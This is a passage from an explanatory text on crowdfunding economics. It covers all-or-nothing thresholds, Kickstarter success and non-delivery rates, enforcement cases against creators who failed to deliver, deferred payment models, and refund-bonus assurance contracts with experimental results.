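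Rondeau, Schulze and Poe (1999), in *Voluntary revelation of the demand for public goods*, also tested a one-shot threshold with a refund, and returned any excess in proportion to contributions. Rose and colleagues report that a group of 45 in that study offered about as much in total as the good was worth to them, while groups of six offered less. This is encouraging for crowdfunding, though generosity may account for part of the result.

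### A threshold for green electricity

The class experiment modelled a real programme. In the 1990s Niagara Mohawk, an electricity company in New York State, planned GreenChoice, a scheme to build a renewable energy plant for 1,200 homes and plant 50,000 trees. Cleaner air is a pure public good. Customers could join for an extra $6 a month. The company needed $864,000, or 12,000 customers for a year, and promised to cancel the programme and refund everybody if it fell short. Any surplus would be used to plant more trees or supply more homes.

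Rose and colleagues telephoned a random sample of households in the Buffalo area, explained the scheme and offered to enrol them. Twenty-nine of the 142 people who completed the interview signed up, or 20%. The rate falls to 16% if people who refused or broke off the interview are counted as declining to enrol. The company had 1.2 million customers and needed only 1% of them to sign up.

This is good evidence that a fair number of people will sign up for a public good under a threshold. It is much weaker evidence that they signed up because of the threshold, since the researchers didn't offer anyone the same scheme without one. They compare their result with a study of voluntary contributions, in which 5.6% to 10% of fully informed customers took part, but that study covered a different programme with different customers.

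The interviewers also asked how the rules affected people's interest. Only about 16% said the minimum level of participation made them more interested, and 27% said it made them less so. The money-back guarantee was far more popular, with 46% more interested and 9% less. Yet people who liked the minimum were more likely to sign up, while liking the guarantee had no detectable association with signing up. Perhaps the people who saw the point of a threshold had been worried about wasting their money, or perhaps people who were keen to join approved of everything about the scheme.

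GreenChoice never collected any money. Niagara Mohawk ran into financial trouble, cut the advertising and suspended the programme. None of the 142 people interviewed remembered hearing of it. Smaller schemes did better. In Traverse City, Michigan, 200 customers agreed to pay about $7.58 extra a month for a windmill, enough to meet the threshold, and only about 5% of those who originally signed up backed out. Everybody knows about local projects of that sort, which is an advantage the theory doesn't include.

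### Kickstarter's record

Creators had launched 624,712 projects by April 2024, according to Kickstarter's *Stats*. Of the 621,784 that had finished, 257,336 had reached their goals, a success rate of 41%. The reference publisher EBSCO, citing Kickstarter's website, reports 292,730 funded projects and 25 million backers as of January 2026, with the success rate still at 41%.

Most campaigns are small. About two thirds of the successful ones raised less than $10,000, and 813 raised $1 million or more. Failed projects made up 59% of the finished ones but attracted only 8% of the money pledged. Their distribution is very lopsided:

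| Share of the goal pledged | Failed projects | Share of all failures | Success rate of projects that got further than this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56,362 | 15% | 46% |
| 1–20% | 238,871 | 66% | 79% |
| 21–40% | 37,997 | 10% | 89% |
| 41–60% | 17,096 | 5% | 95% |
| 61–80% | 7,498 | 2% | 97% |
| 81–99% | 6,622 | 2% | – |

About 81% of failed Kickstarter campaigns raised no more than a fifth of their goal, and hardly any came close. At first sight, this fits the theory of two equilibria, in which campaigns end up at one extreme or the other because people pledge if they believe a project will succeed and stay away if they believe it won't.

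The laboratory results fit that reading less well than one might think. Under Kickstarter's rule, the groups with a refund failed by only a token or two, rather than splitting into successes and collapses. Kickstarter's failures look more like those of the groups without a refund.

Part of the difference is probably that Kickstarter backers can see a campaign's total as it grows, whereas Cadsby and Maynes's students chose privately and learned the total only after the round ended. A backer who finds a campaign at 95% with two days left can see that a modest pledge might complete it. The creator also has a strong reason to ask family for pledges, because missing the last 5% forfeits the other 95% as well. A running total can therefore rescue campaigns that would have been near misses in the laboratory, but it doesn't explain why so many others attract few pledges.

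The simplest explanation for those failures is that few people wanted the project at that price. If a project costs more than its combined value to all potential backers, Bagnoli and Lipman's game has no equilibrium in which it is funded, and better coordination wouldn't help. The 56,362 projects without a single pledge are hard to explain in any other way if people knew about them. Backers aren't charged when a campaign fails, and pledging takes about a minute, so anyone who really wanted a project could have pledged even if they expected it to fail.

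But many people may not have known about the project. Fewer than 3.3% of customers joined GreenChoice when the company relied on bill inserts and brochures, so it would have looked weak judged by sign-ups. When someone phoned customers and explained it, one in five or six joined. Projects that fail because of obscurity, lack of demand or a bad equilibrium all appear in the same row of Kickstarter's table.

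Success rates by category don't settle it either. They range from 23% for technology and 24% for journalism to 61% for dance and 67% for comics. Comics may have loyal readers, lower goals, better-prepared creators or more optimistic backers, and the published figures can't separate these explanations. Kickstarter's *A Year in Review* reports a success rate close to 80% in 2025 for Open Calls, in which the company invites projects on a theme. That is nearly double the usual rate, but those projects might have been better than average or more visible.

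The 79% success rate of projects that pass a fifth of their goal has the same weakness. Early pledges might persuade others to pledge, or they might just be a sign that the project is good. Separating these explanations requires deliberately varying the early money. *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* reports an experiment that did this. The researchers wrote to 3,000 households on behalf of a university's fundraising campaign and varied how much of the goal the university said it already had. Raising that share from 10% to 67% increased contributions nearly sixfold.

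So a head start does cause people to give more, at least to a university. It's unclear why, because a large head start also shrinks the remaining gap and may suggest that some well-informed donor approves of the cause. Still, a sixfold effect makes it hard to believe that weak projects explain all of Kickstarter's failures. I think the campaigns at the very bottom of the table failed mostly because their projects were weak or unknown, and that expectations played a larger role among those that gathered some support.

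### Letting creators keep whatever they raise

Some crowdfunding sites also offer campaigns that let the creator keep the money even if it falls short of the goal. Indiegogo, a Kickstarter rival, made this option well known as "flexible funding". Whether it is better than all-or-nothing funding depends largely on how useful a partly funded project is.

If half a footbridge is useless, a creator who keeps the money from a failed campaign puts each backer in the right-hand column of the table for twenty residents, where a pledge to a failing project loses 30. The laboratory groups without refunds faced the same risk, and cooperation in them often broke down. In the fundraising field experiment, promising donors a refund if the university missed its target increased giving, as Bagnoli and Lipman's theory predicts. Keeping the money would also have left most creators of failed Kickstarter campaigns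 with a fifth or less of what they needed, and with backers waiting for a reward.

Things are different when a project can shrink. A tree-planting scheme that raises half its goal can plant half the trees, and an all-or-nothing rule would throw that away. Backers had pledged $610 million to Kickstarter's unsuccessful projects by April 2024, and the creators received none of it. (They wouldn't have received all of it under the other rule, because some backers would have held back.)

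Flexibility has a less obvious drawback, which Bagnoli and Lipman illustrate with two streetlights. The first costs 1 and is worth 1 to each of two neighbours. The second costs another 1.3 and is worth 0.7 to each, or 1.4 together, so they should build both. Suppose a collector builds as many lights as the money covers, and the neighbours have given the full 2.3. One of them must have given at least 1.15. If she takes back 1, the remaining 1.3 still pays for the first light, so she saves 1 and loses only the second light, which is worth 0.7 to her. No equilibrium of this game pays for both lights, because a contributor can give less without losing the whole project.

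Their remedy is to collect in stages. The neighbours first pay for one light, with a refund if they fall short, and only then start on the second under the same rule. This makes each stage all-or-nothing, but not the project as a whole. Fort Collins, Colorado, did something similar in the 1990s when it set a series of thresholds for up to three wind turbines. By early 1997, enough customers had agreed to pay about $10 extra a month to fund two of them.

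### Most rewards are private goods

Most of what people fund on Kickstarter isn't a public good. Only people who back a board game get a copy of it, for example. Applying the same rule to the footbridge changes the last row of its table. If only those who pledge may cross the bridge, a resident who stays out while the others build it misses a gain of 30 instead of saving 30. Pledging is then at least as good as not pledging in every row. Free-riding disappears because people who don't pay can be excluded, and the threshold plays no part in this.

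Kickstarter campaigns can raise far more than their goals, whereas in Bagnoli and Lipman's equilibria the offers add up to exactly the project's cost. A game designer who reaches the goal on the third day keeps collecting pledges for the rest of the campaign because each new backer wants a copy of the game.

The threshold is still useful for private goods. A print run has fixed costs, and neither the designer nor the first hundred customers want to commit if the next nine hundred don't turn up. Some people may still free-ride in a milder way, by letting others take the risk and then buying the finished product in a shop. Some projects, such as murals and freely available journalism, also benefit people who never paid, but Kickstarter's categories don't separate these projects from the rest.

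Kickstarter's hundreds of thousands of funded projects show that an all-or-nothing rule can coordinate large numbers of strangers who each want something for themselves. There is much less evidence that the rule can coordinate strangers who could benefit without paying. That evidence comes from laboratory groups, a fundraising letter and a few hundred electricity customers.

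## Non-delivery after a Kickstarter project is funded

Non-delivery is a creator's failure to finish a project and provide the promised rewards after collecting the backers' money. Once a campaign for a board game has succeeded, for example, the creator still has to design the game, get it printed and post it to several hundred people. A commitment device binds the backers, but the creator has only made a promise. Kickstarter's terms of use oblige creators to finish their projects and provide the rewards, but the company holds no money back to enforce this.

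### How often creators fail to deliver

The best figures on non-delivery are more than ten years old. *Delivery Rates on Kickstarter* (Mollick, 2015) drew on replies from 47,188 backers and estimated that about 9% of funded projects failed to deliver their rewards, with a possible range of 5% to 14%. Kickstarter invited Ethan Mollick, who studies entrepreneurship at the University of Pennsylvania, to do the study and helped to collect the data, but he analysed them independently and without pay.

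In this survey, Mollick relied on backers to judge whether a reward had failed. He counted the 5.2% of replies in which backers expected never to get the reward, and another 2% in which they had received something other than what the creator promised. Backers of the same project sometimes disagreed, so he calculated the project failure rate in three ways. It was 9.95% if one backer who reported a failure was enough, 8.6% if at least half of those who replied had to report one, and 5.6% if all of them did. The Canada Media Fund's *Failing After a Crowdfunding Campaign* gives a rate of 8.6% to 13.9%, depending on the definition, for projects completed before 2012, which had had more time to fail.

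This measure counts whether backers received their rewards, which can differ from whether the project was completed. Mollick gives the example of an art exhibition that opens as planned but would count as a failure because the backers never get their T-shirts. The opposite error matters more for public goods. A muralist who sends every backer a print would count as having delivered, even if the mural disappoints the neighbourhood. The 9% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often crowdfunding produces the public goods that people paid for.

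The survey may also have missed some failures. Kickstarter questioned 456,751 backers of 65,326 projects, and only 10.3% replied. More than half of the projects had no replies, and the rest averaged 1.56, so many were judged by a single backer. At least one backer replied for 83% of games projects but only 31% of dance projects. Mollick thought this was unlikely to bias the results. He may be right, but if the projects without replies failed twice as often as the others, the 8.6% failure rate would rise to about 13%.

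A further 18.8% of respondents were still waiting for their rewards and still expected them, as GamesIndustry.biz's *9% of Kickstarter projects fail* notes. Mollick didn't count them as failures. If a quarter of them waited in vain, the share of disappointed backers would rise from 7.2% to about 12%. (Many had probably backed recent projects, since the sample ran up to May 2015.)

Projects that raised $1,000 or less failed most often, at a rate of about 13%. The rate was lower for mid-sized projects and then rose gradually towards those that raised $500,000 or more. Mollick told the news site Splinter that small projects faced less scrutiny and very large ones were more complex. Apart from size and category, little that backers could see at the time of funding predicted failure. Mollick found this reassuring because it suggests backers had already avoided the obviously bad projects. It also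 means backers could do little to reduce the remaining risk by choosing more carefully.

Backers of failed projects received at least a partial refund only about 13% of the time, the technology site Motherboard reported. Their main sanction was to withhold support from the creator's later projects. Only 19% would have supported the same creator again, according to the Canada Media Fund, although 73% would have backed someone else. Losing their trust hurts a creator only if he plans to raise more money.

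### Late rewards

Late delivery is far more common than non-delivery, though estimates vary. In the 2015 survey, 65% of respondents agreed that their reward had arrived on time and 17% disagreed, according to the trade site ICv2. *The Dynamics of Crowdfunding* (Mollick, 2013) found that more than 75% of creators delivered late, but it analyzed delays only in design and technology projects, which usually involve manufacturing, whereas the survey covered every category.

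Projects that seek or raise more money tend to be delayed more. Mollick and Kuppuswamy (2014), in *After the Campaign*, surveyed creators who had sought over $5,000 for technology, product design or video games. Most had delivered late and 37% had gone over budget. Projects with larger goals, and those that exceeded their goals by more, had more delays, while creators who had drawn up a complete schedule before launching had fewer. In 2017 Kim, Shaw and colleagues, in *Understanding Trust amid Delays in Crowdfunding*, analysed 4,089 delayed projects of all kinds. They also found that the length of the delay was associated with the goal and the percentage raised, along with the number of backers, the number of reward levels and the creator's experience. They interviewed 14 backers who had experienced delays. Those who saw themselves as supporters or investors generally kept trusting the platform,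 and were more patient than those who thought they were simply buying something.

A campaign can even fail because too many people join it. In 2014, a portable drinks cooler called the Coolest Cooler raised $13.3 million from more than 62,000 backers, according to an article on Kickstarter's website. Each cooler cost much more to make than the $200 the founder initially charged, so every extra backer at that price added to the loss. More than 20,000 backers never received one, and a settlement with the state of Oregon left them eligible for just $20 each before the project shut down in 2019. Reaching the threshold doesn't guarantee enough money for everybody when each backer expects a separate product. An extra contributor can't hurt residents who want a footbridge, because one bridge serves them all.

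Newer research hasn't replaced Mollick's estimate. *Still waiting for rewards?* (Oo, Allison and colleagues, 2026) studied 322 crowdfunded ventures and found that "user entrepreneurs", who develop products to meet their own needs, delivered more promptly than other creators. The paper attributes this to greater interest in the work itself (intrinsic motivation). It compares punctuality across types of creator, so it gives no new overall rate of non-delivery. The article on Kickstarter's site, which mentions events from 2025, still relies on Mollick's range of 5% to 14%. Kickstarter has funded roughly 200,000 projects since his survey, and their failure rate could be higher or lower.

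### Two projects that ended in court

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, brought its first crowdfunding case over a board game called The Doom That Came to Atlantic City. According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2015), Erik Chevalier launched the campaign in May 2012 with a goal of $35,000. The campaign closed a month later with $122,874 from 1,246 backers. Of these backers, 1,067 had pledged at least $75, the price of a copy with a set of pewter figures.

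Chevalier estimated that he would deliver in November 2012. He missed that date and posted occasional updates about patent and manufacturing problems. In June 2013 he told backers the game would be ready within a few months, but in July he cancelled it. He said he had spent the money on forming a company, miniature statues, moving back to Portland, software licences and artists. The FTC alleged that he had never hired artists for the game and had spent the backers' money on rent, personal equipment and licences for a different project. He promised refunds, but most backers never received one.

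Chevalier settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2015) entered a judgment of $111,793.71 against him but suspended it because his sworn financial statement indicated that he couldn't pay. The full amount would fall due, with interest, if a court found that he had hidden or misstated his assets. Otherwise he had to pay nothing, although Motherboard reported that the FTC had required him to refund his backers. The order also barred him from misleading backers in future campaigns and from breaking any refund policy he stated, and it required him to notify the FTC for 18 years of changes such as a new name, address, job or business.

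Game Developer reported that the game's designers formed a partnership with another publisher, Cryptozoic. According to the FTC, the new publisher, not Chevalier, gave every backer a copy of the game, without the pewter figures.

In the other case, the court did award money to backers, but only to a few of them. Edward Polchlopek, also known as Ed Nash, and his company raised $25,146 from 810 people in 2012 for Asylum Playing Cards, a deck with a retro-horror theme. He had estimated delivery for that December, but backers received neither cards nor refunds. The Washington State Office of the Attorney General sued in April 2014, in what it called the first enforcement action of its kind in the country. The court ordered Polchlopek and the company to pay $54,851:

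| Part of the order | Amount |
|---|---|
| Restitution to 31 backers | $668 |
| Civil penalties, at $1,000 for each of 31 violations | $31,000 |
| The state's costs and fees | $23,183 |

The restitution was so small because the attorney general had sued under Washington's consumer protection law on behalf of the state's consumers, and only 31 of the 810 backers lived there. The office advised the other 779 to complain to the attorneys general of their own states.

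The 31 backers were due about $22 each, and the case cost the state about $750 per backer, which nobody would pay to recover $22. If the backers had wanted to sue together, each would have been tempted to free-ride on whoever paid for the lawsuit. Economists have long expected such free-riding when many small investors need to supervise a single borrower.

The penalties could still deter a creator who expected to face them, since the order came to more than twice what the campaign had raised. But a creator who could keep the whole $25,146 would gain on average unless the chance of such an order was above 46%, and the real chance was surely much lower. Kickstarter had funded more than 93,000 projects by the time of Mollick's survey, and by his estimate over 8,000 of them failed. Even if only one in a hundred of those failures was dishonest, that would be more than 80 cases.

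### Holding back part of the money

If the courts are too slow and expensive, backers need another way to give the creator a reason to deliver. Strausz (2017), in *A Theory of Crowdfunding*, works out how they could do this by changing when the creator gets paid. In his model, each potential customer either is willing to pay a price that everybody knows or has no use for the product. Nobody knows beforehand how many people want it.

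A threshold solves that first problem by revealing demand. Suppose a board game costs $30,000 to develop and another $20 per copy, and everyone who wants it will pay $50. Each sale leaves $30 towards the development cost, so the game is worth making if at least 1,000 people want it. With a goal of $50,000, the campaign succeeds if at least 1,000 people pledge and otherwise costs nobody anything.

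Strausz then lets the creator run off with the money and keep a share α of it. The rest is lost, for instance in expected fines, so α is high where enforcement is weak. Running off includes sending out a worthless product that fits the description, or convincingly pretending that the project failed. If α is one half and N people have pledged, the creator makes 30N − 30,000 dollars by delivering and 25N dollars by running off, so delivering is at least as profitable only if N is 6,000 or more. Anyone who understood this would refuse to back a smaller campaign, even though the game is worth making for 1,000 people.

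The remedy is to defer part of the payment. The creator has no money of his own, so he needs $30,000 at the start, but he could receive the rest after developing the game. If he runs at the start, he can then keep only half of $30,000, however many people have pledged:

| Backers | Total pledged | Profit from delivering | Gain from running if he holds all the money | Gain from running if he holds only $30,000 |
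|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $50,000 | $0 | $25,000 | $15,000 |
| 1,300 | $65,000 | $9,000 | $32,500 | $15,000 |
| 1,500 | $75,000 | $15,000 | $37,500 | $15,000 |
| 2,000 | $100,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 | $15,000 |
| 6,000 | $300,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 | $15,000 |

With deferred payment, delivering is at least as profitable as running off once there are 1,500 backers, rather than 6,000. However, this protection leaves some good projects unfunded. If 1,300 people want the game, making it would produce a surplus of $9,000, but the creator could get $15,000 by running off. Backers are safe only if the goal rises from $50,000 to $75,000, and this campaign would then fail. More generally, the goal has to rise by a factor of 1 + α.

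Backers can avoid some of this cost by hiding their number from the creator. Suppose he learns only that the campaign has reached its goal, and thinks 1,200, 1,600 and 2,000 backers are equally likely. Delivering would earn him $6,000, $18,000 or $30,000, an average of $18,000. That is more than the $15,000 from running, so he would deliver. If he knew there were only 1,200 backers, he would run.

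Kickstarter instead pays out immediately and publishes a running total of pledges. Strausz argues that later sales can serve the same purpose. Customers pledge until the campaign reaches its goal, and the remaining customers wait to buy the finished product. Their purchases act as a deferred payment of unknown size, because the creator earns that money only by making the product. In the example, 1,000 backers would hand over $50,000, and the creator would do better to deliver if at least 834 more customers were waiting. Strausz notes that PledgeMusic, a music site whose projects had little or no later market, explicitly deferred payments.

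The evidence for this behaviour is mixed. Mollick told the Canada Media Fund that only about a quarter of funded projects raise much more than they ask for, which fits the idea that pledging slows after the goal is met. But Doom's backers kept pledging until they reached three and a half times the goal, giving Chevalier access to much more money. Pledging might also slow because a creator's friends stop helping once the campaign is funded.

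In a comment on Strausz's article, Hurkens and Ellman (2018) dispute his claim that crowdfunding achieves the best possible outcome in this setting. They say his proof depends on an untenable condition, which in effect lets consumers opt out after learning the creator's costs. The board game example doesn't depend on that condition, because everybody knows the costs from the start.

A more practical limitation is that the model assumes every creator who tries to develop the product succeeds, whereas Mollick says that unsuccessful creators have the most trouble with suppliers. Deferred payment gives a creator a reason to try, but it can't make a factory deliver, and it could leave an honest creator short of cash when costs rise. Someone also has to decide whether the product is good enough to release the remaining money, even if a computer program rather than a company holds it.

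### Goals set too low

In Strausz's model, creators have no reason to set a goal below the break-even point, but real creators do, because the all-or-nothing rule gives them nothing if they miss the goal. Suppose the designer of the board game sets a goal of $30,000 and 700 people pledge $35,000. The campaign succeeds, but developing the game and making 700 copies costs $44,000. He has to find another $9,000 or fail to deliver. Unless the goal reflects what the project really costs, the promise of a refund doesn't protect backers from paying for a project that has too little money to finish.

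*Sustainability of Rewards-Based Crowdfunding* (Wessel, Gleasure and Kauffman, 2021) examined 389,064 Kickstarter campaigns from 2011 to 2020. Campaigns with low goals compared with projects of similar scope, complexity and market were more likely to reach their goals, but less likely to leave backers satisfied with the results.

They measured satisfaction from the comments that backers posted in the year after the promised delivery date. Software scored each comment as positive or negative, and a campaign counted as satisfying its backers if the average score was zero or higher. The measure is rough because many backers never comment and campaigns without comments drop out of the analysis. It also covers every kind of disappointment, including late or poor rewards, so it can't be converted into a rate of non-delivery.

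It is also hard to be sure that the low goal caused the disappointment. Wessel and colleagues suggest that a tight budget leaves a creator with little to spare when a better opportunity comes along, so he neglects what he promised the original backers. They acknowledge that creators who ask for little might instead care less about their projects from the start. Comparing similar campaigns reduces this problem but can't eliminate it, because the data don't measure a creator's commitment. Mollick gave the Canada Media Fund a simpler explanation for the trouble with some films and video games. Creators who ask for less than they need risk raising only the amount they asked for.

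In Strausz's model, backers may need a goal above the break-even point to keep the creator honest, but according to these findings, the creator can improve his chances of funding by setting it below. Kickstarter lets the creator choose the goal, though it screens some projects in other ways and requires a working prototype of any manufactured product. It cancelled a campaign for a laser razor with over $4 million in pledges because the creators had no working prototype. A prototype shows that a creator can make one copy, but doesn't show that the goal would cover the cost of making a thousand.

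## Dominant assurance contracts and refund bonuses

A refund protects backers from paying for a bridge that is never built, but it gives people who expect the appeal to fail no reason to pledge. In 1998, Tabarrok proposed a dominant assurance contract, in which everyone who pledged gets a refund plus a refund bonus from the organiser's own money if the pledges fall short. People who did not pledge get nothing.

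### Why pledging becomes dominant

Let the footbridge again cost 300 and be worth 60 to each of ten residents. The organiser asks each of them for 30, builds only if all ten agree, and promises a bonus of 6 to everyone who agreed if anyone refuses. One resident's gains are:

| What the other nine do | She pledges, refund only | She pledges, refund and bonus | She refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine pledge | 30 | 30 | 0 |
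| At least one refuses | 0 | 6 | 0 |

With the bonus, she does better by pledging in both rows, so pledging is dominant. Everyone pledges, the bridge is built and the organiser never pays a bonus. With only a refund, the second row is a tie, which is enough for the bad equilibrium to persist. If pledging also takes a little trouble, such as a walk to the town hall, the tie becomes a small loss. The bonus only has to outweigh that trouble, so in this simple case a tiny one would be enough.

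A refund bonus can change what people do even when nobody receives it. Tabarrok compares it to deposit insurance, which prevents bank runs because depositors know they would get their money back.

Here, though, the need for all ten pledges prevents free-riding, with or without the bonus. A participant in a seminar that Tabarrok gave, summarised in Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts*, objected that when everyone must pledge, a bonus makes agreement only slightly more likely and costs money if agreement fails. This describes the theory fairly, but "slightly" is a guess about how pessimistic people are.

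The residents may not keep much of the gain. An organiser without competitors could ask for 59 each instead of 30, and pledging would still be each resident's dominant strategy. Tabarrok expects rival organisers to push the price down towards 30, but this requires the residents to agree on an organiser.

### When eight pledges are enough

Requiring everybody is risky. If each resident is 95% likely to sign, all ten sign only 60% of the time, whereas at least eight sign 99% of the time. So let a cheaper design bring the cost down to 240, which eight pledges of 30 cover:

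| How many of the other nine pledge | She pledges | She refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Six or fewer | 6 | 0 |
| Exactly seven | 30 | 0 |
| Eight or nine | 30 | 60 |

In the last row she gains 30 by refusing, so pledging is no longer dominant. A larger bonus would not change that row, because she collects a bonus only if the project fails.

The bonus still rules out the equilibrium in which nobody pledges, since any resident could then pledge and collect 6. Seven pledges aren't an equilibrium either, because any of the other three residents would gain 30 by pledging and getting the bridge built. In every equilibrium where no resident randomizes, exactly eight pledge and two free-ride. There are 45 ways to choose the eight, and the contract doesn't determine which one occurs.

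If the residents can't settle it either, they may all pledge with the same probability, one that makes pledging and refusing equally attractive. Without a bonus, that probability is 75%, and the bridge succeeds 53% of the time. A bonus of 6 raises the probability to about 78% and the success rate to 61%, which is still far from the certainty of the ten-pledge case. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) presents donating as "a win-win" that solves the public good problem, but in its example the good depends on the donor's own gift.

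### Unequal valuations

A flat price also causes problems when people value the bridge differently. Suppose the original bridge, costing 300, is worth 95 to each of five residents and 25 to each of the other five. The total value is still 600, but the second group won't knowingly pay 30 each for something worth 25 to them.

Zubrickas (2014), in *The provision point mechanism with refund bonuses*, lets people pledge any amount and makes the bonus proportional to the pledge. In the version that *Civic Crowdfunding for Agents with Negative Valuations and Agents with Asymmetric Beliefs* (2019) sets out, the organiser puts aside a fixed pool of money, B. If the pledges total X and X is less than the cost, a person who pledged x gets it back along with a bonus of

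(x / X) × B.

Suppose the group that got stuck at 26 each, 40 short of the cost, had a bonus pool of 60. Each member would receive a bonus of 6. If one member raised her pledge to 65, the total would be 299, still short of the cost, but her share of the pool would more than double, to about 13. The others have the same reason to raise their pledges, so competition for the bonus drives the total up to the threshold.

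The pool must not be so large that people prefer to fail. When the total is exactly 300, a resident who has pledged x and values the bridge at v could hold back a penny and collect almost (x / 300) × B. She prefers the bridge only if v − x is at least that much, which means

x ≤ v / (1 + B / 300).

Adding this up over all ten residents gives 300 ≤ 600 / (1 + B / 300), so B can be at most 300. In general, the pool must not exceed the project's net value (its total value minus its cost). *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017) gives this as the condition under which the group always funds the project in equilibrium.

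| Pool | Most that a resident with a value of 95 will pledge | Most that a resident with a value of 25 will pledge | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 79.2 | 20.8 | Many ways of sharing the cost |
| 300 | 47.5 | 12.5 | One way: everybody pays half of their value |
| 360 | 43.2 | 11.4 | The pledges can't reach 300 |

The result in the middle row is attractive because people pay in proportion to their benefit, as they would under what economists call "Lindahl prices", without anyone having to ask what the bridge is worth to each of them. But to get it, the organiser has to know the total value exactly and risk paying 300 in bonuses, which is as much as the bridge costs.

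If the project's total value is uncertain, the organiser may choose a bonus pool that is too large. If the bridge were worth only 340 in total, a pool of 60 would exceed the surplus of 40, and the residents would gain more by missing the threshold and sharing the pool. For this case, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, prove only that a suitable bonus removes every equilibrium in which the project has no chance. A worthwhile project may still fail.

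Tabarrok also analyzed his flat-price contract when valuations are private. In one example, each person's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the good costs nothing to produce. For a large group, the most profitable contract requires about half the people to accept and attracts those with values above about 0.5. It succeeds only half the time, and the bonus has to be about as large as the price.

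The organiser earns very little from this. People will pay only for the difference their own acceptance makes, and it changes the outcome only if the number of acceptances is exactly the number required. The organiser's expected income is therefore the good's value to the least keen person who accepts, times the number required, times the probability of getting exactly that number. For 100 people this is 0.5 × 50 × 0.08, or about 2, although the good is worth about 50 to them. For 10,000 people the income is about 20 and the good is worth about 5,000. The income grows with the square root of the number of people, whereas Tabarrok's article says it grows in proportion to the number.

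*Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that these contracts can't raise much money in most realistic conditions, because it is hard to identify many people who all value a good above some minimum. If an organiser can identify such people, perhaps on a single street, the contract works much more like the ten-resident example.

### A footbridge with a two-minute deadline

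The 2021 experiment resembles the footbridge example with unequal valuations. Cason and colleagues put students at Purdue University in groups of ten and offered them projects that cost 300 experimental dollars each. Each student's value for each project was a private random number between 20 and 100, so a project was worth 600 to the group on average. The lowest total value for any project was 469, so every project was worth funding.

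Each campaign lasted two minutes. Students could pledge as often and as much as they liked but could not withdraw a pledge. Their screens showed every pledge, the running total and the time left. Two projects with different bonus rules competed for pledges in each campaign, and the group could fund both, one or neither. If a project reached 300, everyone in the group received their value for it, whether or not they had pledged, and pledges above 300 brought them no further benefit. If it fell short, students got their pledges back, plus any bonus. One rule paid no bonus, another paid 20% of everything a student had pledged, and a third paid 20% of what the student had pledged in the first minute.

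| | No bonus | 20% on all pledges | 20% on first-minute pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 13 | 11 |
| Projects funded | 74 of 170 (43.5%) | 133 of 220 (60.5%) | 154 of 230 (67.0%) |
| Average shortfall of failed projects | 86.2 | 29.0 | 49.8 |
| Students who pledged nothing to failed projects | 22% | 8% | 8% |
| Average pledged by halfway | 164 | 165 | 234 |
| Campaigns that one more student could profitably complete | 65% | 94% | 89% |
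| Median time at which they reached that point | 88 seconds | 110 seconds | 58 seconds |

Both bonuses raised the success rate by more than chance would explain. The difference between the two bonus versions, 60.5% and 67.0%, could easily be due to chance. The smaller shortfalls are the best evidence for the theory, since they suggest bonuses got rid of the campaigns in which hardly anyone tried.

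Without a bonus, campaigns that started slowly did not recover. Students were less likely to pledge in the second minute if the others had pledged little in the first. Cason and colleagues prove that when pledges are made shouldn't matter to players who respond only to the state of the campaign, because a pledge costs nothing until the deadline. They attribute the effect to conditional cooperation, in which students treat early pledges as a sign of whether the others intend to free-ride. The contribution schedules from Zurich are consistent with this explanation.

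A bonus on all pledges caused a different problem. Almost every campaign reached the point where one student could pledge the rest, but typically with only ten seconds left. Reaching that point ten seconds earlier made success about 8% more likely. Students who expected a bonus if the project failed were in less of a hurry to rescue it, so they waited for one another, and then a flurry of last-second pledges either overshot the threshold or missed it. The waiting grew worse as the students gained experience, and success rates fell in every version of the experiment.

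*Civic Crowdfunding for Agents with Negative Valuations and Agents with Asymmetric Beliefs* predicts this race to the deadline because the proportional bonus does not depend on when a pledge is made. The first-minute rule is one way to prevent it. *Designing Refund Bonus Schemes for Provision Point Mechanism in Civic Crowdfunding* (2018) proposes others, in which the bonus for a given pledge shrinks as the campaign goes on. It proves that a bonus that is larger for larger pledges and smaller for later ones is enough to produce an equilibrium without free-riding or a last-minute race. Its supporting evidence comes from simulations rather than experiments with people.

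Bonuses also made the outcome more equal. A student offered a 20% bonus if funding fails won't accept a share of the cost that leaves her worse off than the bonus would, which rules out the most unequal splits.

Cason and colleagues tried five other designs with four groups each. One paid a flat bonus of 6 to anyone who had pledged at least 30, which is nearly the contract in the first table above, and 63% of its projects were funded. With a flat bonus of 3, 50% were funded. Paying 6 only to the first five students to pledge 30 funded 48%, and raising the qualifying pledge to 50 increased that to 56%. A 10% bonus on pledges made in the first minute funded 49%. All five rates were above 43.5%, some only narrowly, and more generous bonuses tended to fund more projects.

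### Whether bonuses pay for themselves

The organiser has to pay refund bonuses when a campaign fails, but Cason and colleagues argue that the extra successes can cover this cost. Their calculation assumes that the organiser can build the project for 273, sets the threshold at 300, a markup of about 10%, and keeps the difference. Without a bonus, 43.5% of campaigns succeed and a success earns the organiser 35.4, for an average of 15.4 per campaign. With the first-minute bonus, 67% succeed and a success earns about 43.6, for an average of 29.2. Subtracting an average of 12.8 in bonuses leaves 16.4, slightly more than the organiser earns without a bonus.

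| | No bonus | 20% on all pledges | 20% on first-minute pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average bonus paid per campaign | 0 | 21.4 | 12.8 |
| Organiser's average return if the project costs 273 | 15.4 | 3.1 | 16.4 |
| Organiser's average return if the project costs 250 | 25.4 | 17.0 | 31.8 |
| Return at a cost of 273 if pledgers get the excess back | 11.8 | −5.1 | 5.3 |
| Return at a cost of 250 if pledgers get the excess back | 21.8 | 8.8 | 20.7 |

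The claim holds for the first-minute bonus but not for the bonus on all pledges, which earned the organiser less than offering no bonus. At the lower markup, even the first-minute bonus earned only 1 more than no bonus, well within the margin of error.

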